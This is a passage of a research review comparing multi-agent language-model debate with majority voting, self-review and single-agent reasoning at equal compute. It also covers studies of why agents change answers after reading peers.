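If the theorem described real debates well, the agents' mean accuracy would stay level from round to round. Choi and colleagues tracked it over five rounds of full exchange and describe the results as essentially flat. Qwen's accuracy did stay nearly level on sentence completion, going from 79.0% to 78.7%, but it fell from 77.4% to 72.9% on GSM8K and from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic.

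A larger change may have come before these measurements began. Qwen's mean accuracy on arithmetic was 54.0% in round 1, compared with 81.4% for a single agent. The paper calls the independent answers round 0, so round 1 probably refers to the answers after the first exchange. If so, reading one another's work made the agents much worse at arithmetic, which a neutral process can't explain.

The results of a more direct test matched the theorem more closely. Choi and colleagues reran individual rounds of sparse debates on formal logic five times each, and average accuracy after a round was within 2.3 points of accuracy before it. The martingale is therefore a reasonable approximation for some tasks, but where it fails for Qwen, accuracy mostly falls.

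### What the counts leave out

In the counting model, a careful derivation and a lucky guess each add one to an answer's count. This doesn't explain what happened in the download problem, because under the model, reading Bard's answer of 100 minutes should have raised only the count for 100 and made ChatGPT less likely to answer 160.

Yoa and colleagues compare the theorem with an opposing one from a 2025 paper by Hu and colleagues, in which agents infer a hidden concept, such as the correct reading of a problem, from the full text of one another's responses. An agent's belief in a concept $\theta$ is proportional to

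$$P(\theta)\,P(x \mid \theta)\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta)$$

Here $x$ is the question and $z_j$ is the response of agent $j$. A response now counts for more if it would be unlikely were the concept false. Suppose four agents give loose arguments for a wrong answer, each 1.5 times as likely to appear if that answer is right. A fifth agent gives a derivation of the right answer that is 20 times as likely to appear if that answer is right. Starting from even odds, a reader should favour the fifth agent's answer by $20/1.5^4$, or about 4 to 1. The counting model would count four responses for the wrong answer and one for the right one.

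Hu and colleagues prove that debate can beat voting if at least one agent starts with a response that fits the true concept better than any other. The two theorems assume different things about how agents read, so they don't contradict each other. Which one applies depends on whether real models give a good argument more weight than a bad one. Multiplying the probabilities also treats the responses as independent evidence, but *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) points out that correlated answers can entrench a misconception that the agents share.

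Yoa and colleagues prove a guarantee for their leader-based method, but it relies on similar assumptions. Suppose the leader is uncertain about 30% of questions, a peer supplies a strong correct response for half of those, and reading it raises the leader's chance of answering correctly by 20 percentage points. Overall accuracy then rises by at least 3 points, provided that consulting peers doesn't lower accuracy on average when none of them has a strong correct response. This last assumption needs testing, because agents can change right answers to wrong ones.

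*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) keeps the counts and adds a term for the agent's private critique of the debate. In the earlier example, a critique that adds one count to the right answer raises the expected belief in that answer from 0.6 to 7/11 (about 0.64), while one that adds a count to the wrong answer lowers it to 6/11 (about 0.55). The paper argues that training can make the critique favour the truth. Without such training, debate, like self-review, depends on the ability to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

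Confidence could also give better answers more influence. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first repeated the comparison between debate and voting with five agents and five rounds. Debate beat voting on three of eight test sets with Qwen2.5-7B and on two with Llama-3.1-8B. They then trained the agents to give each answer a confidence score from 0 to 10 and to use one another's scores. In their version of the counting model, expected belief rises if more confident answers are more often right. The trained agents beat the original majority vote on all eight sets with Qwen and on seven with Llama.

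Some of that gain may come from the training, which also rewarded correct answers. Agents trained without the confidence reward did worse on nearly every set, so confidence probably contributed to the gain. Zhu and colleagues did not report a majority vote over the trained model's independent answers, which would show whether the debate was still necessary.

Zhu and colleagues also proposed sampling ten answers and starting the debate with the five that include the most distinct ones. This makes it more likely that the right answer is present, but it discards information about how many samples agreed. If six of the ten samples are right and the other four are all different, the selected five contain one right answer and four wrong ones. The paper proves that the selection helps if debate succeeds at least as often when it starts with more distinct answers. In this example, agents that only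 count answers would do worse. In practice, the selection usually improved on standard debate, which suggests that agents do more than count.

### Protecting right answers

Choi and colleagues tested how much debate would improve if agents never abandoned a right answer. In their oracle variant, the software checks each answer against the key and locks it in as soon as it is right. For Qwen with a full exchange and five rounds, average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.9%, six points above the vote without debate. The variant is not usable in practice because, like the self-correction experiments that used answer keys, it requires knowing the right answers in advance.

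Even the oracle scored only 94% on arithmetic, below the vote's 99%. This can happen because a vote can be right even when most agents are wrong. If two agents are right and the other three each give a different wrong answer, the right answer wins. If those three then agree on one wrong answer, it wins three to two, even though no agent has given up a right answer.

Two practical variants from Choi and colleagues use the majority answer in place of the answer key. In Conformist, an agent keeps its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In Follower, an agent adopts the majority answer with 30% probability and otherwise writes a new one. With five rounds of full exchange, Conformist averaged 75.2% and Follower 75.8%. Both improved on standard debate, but neither reached the vote's 76.9% in any set-up. Both work by limiting how far debate can move agents from the majority, so it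 is unsurprising that they come close to the vote without beating it.

### Voting or agreement

Most of these experiments end with a simple vote, but agents can also talk until they agree. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven decision rules using three Llama 3 8B agents with expert personas. Three of the rules required agreement from more than half of the agents, more than two-thirds, or all of them. The other four had agents vote by choosing one answer, ranking the answers, dividing 25 points among them, or approving as many as they liked.

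The approval vote failed to reach a decision in 59% of cases, because agents often approved every answer. The voting averages below exclude it. The SQuAD 2.0 scores measure overlap with a reference answer, and the other scores are accuracy in percent.

| Method | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | SQuAD 2.0 | StrategyQA | MuSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, chain of thought | 53.1 | 32.2 | 29.9 | 53.8 | 55.5 | 29.5 |
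| Voting | 51.7 | 31.1 | 29.7 | 56.7 | 58.6 | 54.8 |
| Consensus | 54.0 | 36.0 | 31.0 | 43.6 | 58.4 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for the first three benchmarks, which test knowledge, and voting for the last three, which test reasoning. They suggest that consensus makes agents check a statement repeatedly, while voting keeps several lines of reasoning open. The evidence for this general rule is weak. Voting's average lead of 13.2 points on reasoning comes almost entirely from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, and MuSR, a set of murder mysteries. On StrategyQA, the difference was 0.2 points. On SQuAD 2.0, consensus did better on questions the text didn't answer.

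Agents could vote only after the third round, while consensus could end a debate in the first. Debates averaged 3.38 rounds with voting and 1.42 with consensus, so the length of discussion may explain some of the difference in scores.

A third option is to let a judge decide. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes an experiment in which a judge did better than a majority vote when the agents still disagreed after the last round. But a single biased judge can determine the result.

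In a separate test on StrategyQA, Kaesberg and colleagues varied the number of agents and rounds. Accuracy rose slightly with more agents and fell slightly with more discussion before the vote, as one would expect if most of the benefit came from collecting separate answers. Their standard procedure lost some of that benefit because agents spoke in turn, so most had read another agent's solution before writing their own. Performance improved by up to 3.3% when every agent drafted an answer before the discussion began.

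## Debate compared with a single model at equal cost

A vote over the agents' first answers uses much less computation than the debate that follows. Five agents that answer once and then debate for two rounds write 15 responses and read 40 messages from their peers. A developer could instead use that computation to take a majority vote over 15 or more independent answers, let one model think for longer, or run a larger model. Debate often beats a single short answer, but so do most other ways of using more computation. To find out whether debate is worth using, researchers have to compare it with the best alternative that uses the same amount of computation.

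### What a debate costs

*The Cost of Consensus* compared two kinds of team, each with ten copies of a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the debating teams, each agent read the other nine agents' answers and shortened rationales before revising. In the other teams, each agent reviewed only its own previous answer. Both kinds of team voted after the third round, and the only difference between them was whether agents saw their peers' text. The benchmarks included GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger, unusual numbers, and MMLU-Hard, which contains university-level questions on subjects such as physics and formal logic.

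| Model and benchmark | Debate | Self-review and vote |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 20.7% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 45.0% | 47.7% |

The two differences for Llama could be due to chance. In the paper, debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-review. A single Qwen agent with ten times the usual output limit scored 6 points higher than debate on MMLU-Hard while using a fraction of the tokens.

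Most of the extra tokens in a debate come from reading. On GSM-Hard, the debating Qwen agents read 15,812 tokens per problem and wrote 2,428, while the self-reviewing agents read 3,060 and wrote 2,336. If read and written tokens cost the same, the debate was 3.4 times as expensive. Commercial services often charge more for written tokens. If they charge four times as much, the debate was 2.1 times as expensive.

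The experiment may have put debate at a disadvantage. To keep prompts short, the software cut each peer's rationale to 140 tokens, so agents may have read arguments that broke off before the decisive step.

### Reading and thinking from one budget

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, developed a theory for the case where an agent's reading and writing share a fixed number of tokens, $W$. The room left for thinking is

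$$g = W - H - c, \qquad H = q + (n-1)m$$

Here $H$ is what the agent reads and $c$ is a small fixed overhead. The agent reads a question of $q$ tokens and a message of $m$ tokens from each of the other $n-1$ agents. In a vote without debate, an agent reads only the question.

In the GSM8K experiments, a question averaged 128 tokens, a message took 320 and the overhead was 64. With 1,600 tokens per agent, each agent in a debate of four has 448 left for thinking after the question, the overhead and three messages. A fifth agent adds another message, which reduces that to 128. An agent that only votes has 1,408 left, regardless of the number of voters.

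To estimate what this does to accuracy, Nguyen and colleagues cut single agents off at different lengths and fitted a curve to the results:

$$\beta(g) = p_{\max}\,\frac{g^{\kappa}}{g^{\kappa}+g_0^{\kappa}}$$

The ceiling $p_{\max}$ is the agent's accuracy with unlimited room, $g_0$ is the room at which it reaches half the ceiling, and $\kappa$ sets how steeply accuracy rises. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the ceiling is 87.4%, $g_0$ is 256 tokens and $\kappa$ is 6.9. The curve gives 85.6% accuracy with 448 tokens of room and below 1% with 128. With 1,600 tokens each, four agents can debate with almost no loss of accuracy, but adding a fifth leaves none of them enough room to finish a solution.

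A larger group also adds less to a vote than its size suggests, because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two agents' errors, $n$ agents are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+\rho(n-1)}$$

independent votes. Five agents with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 5/2.2, or about 2.3 votes. Fifteen are worth 2.9, and no number of agents can exceed $1/\rho$, or about 3.3. The correlations that Nguyen and colleagues measured were higher, from 0.34 to 0.80. At 0.80, five agents are worth 1.2 votes. This limit applies to voting with or without debate, so spending a debate's budget on more votes also brings diminishing returns.

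The two parts of the theory combine in an estimate of the vote's accuracy:

$$A(n) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta(n)\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}(n)}}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is the probability that an agent gives the right answer minus the probability that it gives the most common wrong one, $\sigma$ measures how much a single vote varies, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In a debate with limited room, each new agent adds less to $n_{\text{eff}}$ than the last and also lowers $\delta$, so accuracy peaks at some group size. Nguyen and colleagues could estimate that size without running a debate, and accuracy at their estimated sizes averaged 1.4 points below accuracy at the best size in hindsight.

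### When reading peers is worth the room

Debate can beat voting in this theory only if the peers' text makes an agent better at the task by more than the lost room makes it worse. Let $\phi(g) = \beta(g)/p_{\max}$ be the share of its ceiling that an agent reaches with $g$ tokens, and let $\Delta p$ be the amount by which reading peers raises the ceiling. The condition is

$$\Delta p\,\phi(g_{\text{debate}}) > p_{\max}\left[\phi(g_{\text{vote}})-\phi(g_{\text{debate}})\right]$$

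To measure $\Delta p$, Nguyen and colleagues gave agents ample room and compared revisions made with and without one peer's answer. Seeing the peer's answer raised Falcon3-7B's accuracy by 2.3 points on GSM8K and 4.1 on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions from many subjects, but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 2.0 and 3.8. The martingale result would predict no change on average, and the four changes do average close to zero, although none is close to zero individually.

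If four peers raised Falcon's ceiling on MMLU-Pro by the same 4.1 points, their text would add about 3.7 points to each agent's accuracy at 2,500 tokens per agent, but the lost room would subtract about 4.4. At 3,200 tokens, the text would add 4.0 points and the lost room would subtract less than 1, so debate would be more accurate than a single model.

Nguyen and colleagues compared debate with self-consistency in 980 settings, which combined five models, four benchmarks, seven budgets from 1,200 to 6,500 tokens and groups of two to eight agents. Self-consistency matched or beat debate in 93% of them. It was significantly better in 57% and debate in 0.5%, with no significant difference in the rest. Debate had an advantage because its agents each wrote two responses, while the self-consistency agents wrote only one.

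The 93% figure includes many debates that nobody would choose to run, such as eight agents with 1,200 tokens each. Averaged over all settings, voting scored 69.3% and debate 55.0%. When the researchers picked debate's best group size for each budget, voting averaged 69.4% and debate 67.8%. With 6,000 tokens or more, Qwen2.5-7B's voting and debate scores on GSM8K were indistinguishable. This is strong evidence that debate wastes a small budget, but with a larger one, voting's advantage is mainly that it is simpler and cheaper.

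### Debate with separate contexts

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, reached the opposite verdict. They gave 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions to Llama 3.1 70B and compared each method's best score within about 20 times the computing time of one chain of thought:

| Method | Best set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 1 answer | 64.3% |
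| Self-consistency | 10 answers | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 models, 4 layers | 71.4% |

In mixture-of-agents, several copies of the model first answer independently. In each later layer, copies read all the previous layer's answers and write improved ones, until a single copy in the last layer combines them. The best set-up involved 16 responses. An agent in a later layer sees only the previous layer's answers, whereas a debating agent's context grows with every round because it keeps its earlier exchanges.

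One reason for the different conclusion is how much of the budget reading uses. Each agent in this experiment had its own context, so reading a peer's message left it just as much room to reason. Reading still took some time, but not much, because a model can process prompt tokens together but must write its reply one token at a time. With Wunderlich and colleagues' formulas and hardware figures, writing a token takes about 12.5 times as long as reading one. At that ratio, the Qwen debate on GSM-Hard that used 3.4 times as many tokens as self-review would take only 1.4 times as long.

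The tokens spent on reading other agents' text can't be the whole explanation. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B did significantly worse in debate than in voting at most group sizes, even with 6,500 tokens per agent, the most the experiment allowed. Reading its peers' text evidently made it less accurate. A model with 70 billion parameters may be better at using good advice and ignoring bad advice.

Debate's lead of 1.3 points is also small compared with the margin of error of about 3 points on each score. The researchers picked the best of several set-ups for each method after seeing the results. Debate and mixture-of-agents have two quantities to vary, so they had more chances of scoring well by chance than self-consistency, which has one. The evidence for mixture-of-agents is stronger, since its accuracy kept rising as the system grew, while debate's fell with more than four agents. Wunderlich and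 colleagues recommend self-consistency for budgets up to about three times that of a single chain of thought.

A larger model was a better use of computing time than any of these methods. With Llama 3.1 8B, none of the set-ups reached 53%, although the largest ones took longer to run than it took the 70B model to produce a single answer.

### One agent with a longer chain of thought

A single reasoning model can instead use the whole token budget for one chain of thought. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave a single agent and several kinds of multi-agent team the same cap on thinking tokens. In their version of debate, two agents answered and criticised each other, and another model call chose the final answer. The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue and required connecting several facts. The table gives average accuracy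 over four models and both benchmarks.

| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% |

With a 100-token cap, the models barely reasoned. The cap did not cover prompts or final answers, so the debaters could still write answers and read criticism, which may explain their lead. With larger budgets, the single agent was either the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best.

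Tran and Kiela support this result with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. If $Y$ is the right answer, $C$ is everything a single agent has in its context, and $M$ is a set of messages computed from $C$, then

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

Debate messages cannot contain more information about the answer than the context they came from, so an ideal reader would do at least as well with the context as with the messages. Real models are not ideal readers, and a peer's message could help them by making the information easier to use. Writing a chain of thought raises accuracy in this way, even though it adds no information beyond the question and the model's knowledge.

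Tran and Kiela accept that a team may do better when a single agent can't use its context well, and tested this by corrupting the context given to Qwen3-30B. When they masked 70% of the tokens or replaced them with random ones, a team that worked through the problem in steps overtook the single agent. When they added irrelevant sentences, the single agent stayed ahead. They did not run this test on debate.

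Systems with the same token cap can also use different numbers of tokens. With a cap of 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent typically wrote fewer than 300 tokens of visible thought, and a team that worked in steps wrote about twice as many. Telling the single agent to consider several readings of the question before answering made it think for longer. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue with a cap of 5,000, this instruction raised accuracy from 41.9% to 45.5%, compared with 47.0% for debate. Much of debate's lead in that test may have come from getting the model to use more of the tokens it was allowed.

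Small models without reasoning training can't benefit from a higher token limit in this way. Nguyen and colleagues let single agents write up to 8,192 tokens, but the agents stopped after about 275 on GSM8K. Debate beat these agents by 4.9 points with Qwen and 9.9 with Falcon. Self-consistency produced the same gain without exchanging messages.

### Tasks that suit a team

The comparisons so far use questions that an agent can answer from its prompt and its own knowledge. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested agents that search, run code and act over many steps. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on up to six benchmarks, both as single agents and in four kinds of team. In the first kind, the agents debated until they agreed, and in the second they worked separately. In the third, a coordinator assigned and checked their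 work, and the fourth combined a coordinator with messages between agents.

| Task | One agent | Debate | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 60.9% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 49.4% | −5.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 33.2% | −41.5% |

The largest gain over a single agent was 80.8%, which teams with a coordinator achieved on financial analysis. Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on the planning task. The average change over all tasks and teams was −0.3%.

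Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast to whether the work divides into independent parts. To assess a merger, one agent can read the news, another the company's filings and a third the effects on its operations, and a coordinator can combine their findings. To craft a diorite wall in Minecraft, an agent has to look up the recipe, place six blocks and craft the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, though only the third job was necessary. Their messages to each other used tokens that a single agent would have used on the task.

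Even on financial analysis, most of the gain didn't depend on discussion. Agents that worked separately scored 57% higher than a single agent, which is about three quarters of the gain that debating agents achieved.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, because there is less left to improve. Their results include exceptions. Debate helped on the office tasks, where a single agent already succeeded 63% of the time. On command-line tasks, where a single agent succeeded only 34% of the time, teams with a coordinator did 19% worse. The command-line results, like those for fixing software, come from only 20 tasks per set-up. How far a task can be divided seems to be a better guide to whether adding agents will help than the 45% threshold.

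These results are weaker evidence about debate at equal cost than they appear to be. Kim and colleagues describe the budgets as matched, but a debating team took 26.1 turns on average and a single agent took 7.2. None of the teams used a majority vote over independent attempts, and the program that merged the separate agents' work joined their outputs without comparing them.

### Mixed models, diverse answers and confidence

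Defenders of debate object that most of these experiments use copies of one model, which have little to teach one another. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Hangfan Zhang and colleagues, *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*, which calls for teams of different models. Different models should make different mistakes. If $K$ models each supply an equal share of $n$ agents, the number of effective votes becomes

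$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+\rho_w\left(\frac{n}{K}-1\right)+\rho_b\left(n-\frac{n}{K}\right)}$$

where $\rho_w$ is the error correlation between copies of the same model and $\rho_b$ the correlation between different models. Suppose these are 0.6 and 0.3. Four copies of one model are then worth 1.4 votes, and two copies each of two models are worth 1.8.

A vote without debate gets the same benefit from mixing models, so a mixed debate should be compared with a vote among the same models. Nguyen and colleagues did not run that comparison. Their theory allows that debate could do better than the vote if one model has information that another lacks. The download problem in Du and colleagues' paper, where ChatGPT found the right answer after reading Bard's wrong one, may be an example.

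Mixing models can also mean including a weaker one. In Wunderlich and colleagues' experiment, a mixture-of-agents with three 70B and two 8B models scored 67.5%, while one with only three 70B models scored 70.1%. In Kim and colleagues' web research task, mixed debating teams scored 2 points higher on average than teams of only the stronger model. Mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 points lower.

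Another reply is that debate needs better first answers and better signals about which agents to trust. Zhu and colleagues tried to supply these with diverse first answers and trained confidence scores. The training addresses a real weakness, since in *The Cost of Consensus* untrained agents were badly overconfident in every set-up, and debate made their confidence a less reliable sign of which answers were right.

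Both changes require extra computation. Choosing five diverse answers from ten requires ten samples, and five rounds among five agents add 25 more responses. A single-model vote with equal compute would therefore use at least 35 answers, even before counting the messages the agents read. That vote might still not match the debate's accuracy, because 35 answers with an error correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only 1.9 independent votes, compared with 1.7 for five answers. Zhu and colleagues' gains could therefore hold up at equal compute, but a test would also have to include the trained model's answers in the vote.

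### Weak, middling and strong models

Debate could help models of middling ability most, because a weak model can't tell good advice from bad and a strong one has few errors left to correct. Nguyen and colleagues found this pattern in self-review. Llama-3.2-3B, the weakest of their five models, gained nothing on any benchmark. Gemma-3-12B started at 92.7% on GSM8K and gained at most 0.9 points. Falcon3-7B, which is between them in ability, gained up to 6.7 points on MMLU-Pro. These are the best results over several budgets and numbers of rounds, so they overstate what a developer could expect. In debate, a model may also respond differently to a peer's text than to its own.

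The studies also cover very different models, and they hold different things equal:

| Study | Strongest models | Held equal | Compared with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Cost of Consensus* | Open models, 7–8B | Agents and rounds | Self-review and a vote |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Open models, 3–12B | Agents and tokens for each | Majority vote |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | Range of computing time | Majority vote, mixture-of-agents |
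| Tran and Kiela | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cap on thinking tokens | One agent, other teams |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Nominal limit on steps | One agent, other teams |

The clearest evidence that voting beats debate comes from small models that write a few hundred tokens per answer. Reasoning models can write thousands, so a peer's short solution takes up a smaller share of their token budget, but they also need more tokens to finish their own. Only the last two studies include models that were at the frontier in 2025, and neither compares debate with a simple majority vote. Tran and Kiela came closest by testing a team whose members answered independently before a judge picked the best answer. With 10,000 thinking tokens, that team and the debating team both averaged 42.0%.

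## Why agents change their answers after reading other agents

Models change their answers even when someone only asks them to reconsider, so an agent that changes its answer during a debate may not have learned anything from the other agents. Early debate experiments rarely measured how often this request alone changes answers. Without that figure, researchers can't tell how many of the changes in a debate the other agents caused.

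### Flips that need no peers

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used five GPT-4o agents to study why agents change their answers after reading each other's work. The agents first answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions separately and disagreed on about a fifth of them. For 1,040 of these, each agent then answered again in three separate runs, always starting from its original answer. In one run, the agent saw only its own work. In another, it also saw its peers' answers, and in the third it saw their reasoning too.

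| What the agent saw | Answers changed | Individual accuracy | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, before any review | – | 36.9% | 76.2% |
| Its own work | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.4% |
| Peers' answers | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.2% |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.4% |

The first two columns of figures cover the disputed questions, and the vote covers all 4,900 questions. Agents changed more than a third of their answers when they reconsidered alone. 55% of the changes made after seeing peers' answers came from agents that also changed their answer when they reconsidered alone.

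In 3,277 cases, the agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone. In 960 of these (29.3%), it switched to a peer's answer after seeing it, which is conformity in the strict sense. Of these changes, 349 corrected a wrong answer, 295 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

The 29.3% probably overstates the peers' effect, because GPT-4o does not always give the same answer to the same prompt. When Hao and colleagues sent it identical prompts from another benchmark, GPQA, pairs of answers differed 22.4% of the time. Some agents that kept their answer in the solitary run would therefore have changed it in another solitary run, and some of those changes would have matched a peer's answer by chance. Models also differ in how often they change their answers when reconsidering alone. On disputed questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of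 its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%.

Conformity corrected somewhat more answers than it spoiled, even though there were fewer opportunities for correction. Of the 1,811 stable agents that started with a wrong answer, 891 had no peer with the right one. Conformity corrected 38% of the other 920, and it spoiled 20% of the 1,466 right answers. Part of this gap exists because agents with wrong answers often had fewer peers who agreed with them. After adjusting for this, Hao and colleagues estimate that the rates were 33.1% for corrections and 24.4% for new errors. GPT-4o therefore did somewhat better than an agent that only counts its peers' answers.

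The number of peers giving an answer still mattered a great deal. In another experiment, Hao and colleagues used the answer key to control how many of an agent's four peers were right. The agent's accuracy was 5.6% when none of them was right, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. The largest increase was between one and two correct peers, when the wrong answer no longer had a majority.

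Individual accuracy rose each time the agents were shown more, but their vote was no more accurate after a full debate than after solitary review. This can happen because many corrections don't change the vote. If three of five agents are right and debate persuades the other two, individual accuracy rises from 60% to 100%, but the vote was already right. Compared with solitary review, debate turned 107 wrong votes right and 107 right votes wrong, and it used 57% more tokens.

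One possible remedy is to tell agents to think independently when they seem likely to give in. Hao and colleagues could predict fairly well which agents would adopt a peer's answer, but not whether the change would help. They gave this instruction to the 20% of agents most likely to adopt a peer's answer. It prevented corrections as well as new errors, and accuracy did not detectably change. The instruction did raise accuracy by 14.6 points in a high-risk group, but the researchers had selected that group using the answer key, which nobody would have in practice.

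### Answers settled before the reasoning

When an agent writes out its reasoning after reading its peers, it may be weighing their arguments, or it may be justifying a choice it would make anyway. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three small open-weight models. Three copies of the same model debated 2,400 questions about knowledge, values and safety for three rounds. In a matched control, the copies reconsidered their answers for three rounds without seeing one another's responses.

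The test has four steps:

1. The researchers pick a response in which an agent changed its answer.
2. They return to the point where the agent has read the messages for that round but has not written any reasoning.
3. They add the opening of the final-answer line, so that the model has to choose an option immediately.
4. They check whether its most likely choice is the answer it went on to give in the full response.

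If the two match, the change was already settled when the agent finished reading.

| Model | Changes already settled, debate | Changes already settled, alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

When agents kept their answers, the forced choice matched the final answer 97% to 99% of the time in both conditions, so forcing an early choice does not by itself make answers unreliable. The difference between debate and solitary review also appeared when Batra and colleagues compared them on the same questions, at 40.9 points for Qwen, 15.6 for Llama and 35.9 for Gemma.

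They ran two further controls on Qwen. In the first, before forcing the answer, they inserted a neutral sentence repeated to the length of the agent's own reasoning. The gap between debate and solitary review remained, so it does not depend on the number of tokens before the answer. In the second, they inserted reasoning that Qwen had written for a different question, and the gap fell from 43.0 points to 4.6. An early choice is therefore "settled" only in the sense that the model would give this answer if it had to answer at once, and the text that follows can still change it.

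The comparison is also uneven, because in a debate the new answer is usually already in the context, in a peer's message, while an agent working alone has to come up with it. This makes a high rate of early matches less surprising. The results show that an agent often needs no reasoning of its own to switch, so the reasons it then writes may be a poor explanation of why it switched. They don't show that agents ignored their peers' arguments, since a model processes those arguments as it reads.

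### What makes a message influential

To find out which part of a message has the most influence, Batra and colleagues measured how strongly a model preferred a peer's answer $Y$ to its own previous answer $X$:

$$m = \log p(Y) - \log p(X)$$

Adding $\delta$ to $m$ multiplies the odds of $Y$ over $X$ by $e^{\delta}$. On Qwen, showing only the peers' final answers raised $m$ by 0.59, multiplying the odds by 1.8. Showing their reasoning without the final-answer line raised $m$ by 1.31, multiplying the odds by 3.7. Reasoning therefore accounted for about 69% of the sum of the two increases on Qwen, and 60% on Gemma. These shares may be too high, because reasoning often reveals the answer even without the final-answer line.

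Agents' answers also depended on how the prompt described the peer. Some prompts described a tenured professor in the field and others an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. In a separate test, the researchers swapped the labels on two responses, so that a peer's text appeared as the agent's own earlier answer. The table shows how much each change multiplied the odds that the agent chose the answer the text supported.

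| Change to the prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong track record instead of poor | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| Professor instead of member of the public | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Agent's own text instead of a peer's | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

All three models gave more weight to a stated track record than to status. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. Preferring evidence of reliability to a title is sensible, but the agents could not check either, so a false claim of a strong record would presumably have been as persuasive as a true one.

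Agents prefer text labelled as their own, which helps explain why they don't simply adopt whatever they read last. Moving the agent's own answer before or after the peers' messages had almost no effect.

These influences add up over a debate. On questions where the program could read every answer, three rounds of debate raised accuracy over the initial vote by 1.2 points for Qwen and Gemma and 0.5 for Llama, though the gain for Llama could be due to chance. Unanimous wrong answers were more common after debate than after solitary review, by 3.1 points for Qwen, 7.4 for Llama and 3.6 for Gemma. Many of these groups would presumably have chosen the wrong answer two to one anyway, so the main harm is to anyone who treats unanimity as a sign of reliability.

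When groups began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, they settled on the majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases, depending on the model. After twelve rounds of debate, at least 94% of the groups that had disagreed at first were unanimous, compared with about 36% of groups whose members reconsidered alone. By then, the votes of three debating agents were equivalent to barely more than one independent vote.

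### Disagreement without a change of answer

Agents can also argue at length without changing their answers. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had two or three models debate 50 political and social survey questions that have no correct answer. Some groups used only GPT-5.6 models, and others combined one of these with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, from two other developers. Before each turn, a model got a friendly instruction to seek common ground, a hostile one to challenge each position, or no instruction about tone. It then wrote a reply, rated how much it agreed with the message it was answering, and stated its current choice.

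The models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies after friendly instructions, but in only 10% to 19% after hostile ones. A separate model that read the replies without seeing these ratings mostly gave the same ratings, so the tone had changed the arguments as well as the ratings. Yet 92.2% to 96.6% of the models' final choices matched their initial ones. When Qian secretly instructed one model to oppose the other's main conclusion, the other model changed its choice in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the instruction.

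Much of the difference between these rates and the 50.6% in the GPT-4o experiment comes from the choice of questions. Hao and colleagues counted flips only on questions where the agents disagreed. If the agents had kept all their answers on the other questions, the overall rate would have been about 11%. Qian included questions whether or not the models initially disagreed. Even without an instruction about tone, the models reported strong agreement in 65% to 92% of replies, which suggests that they often agreed from the start.

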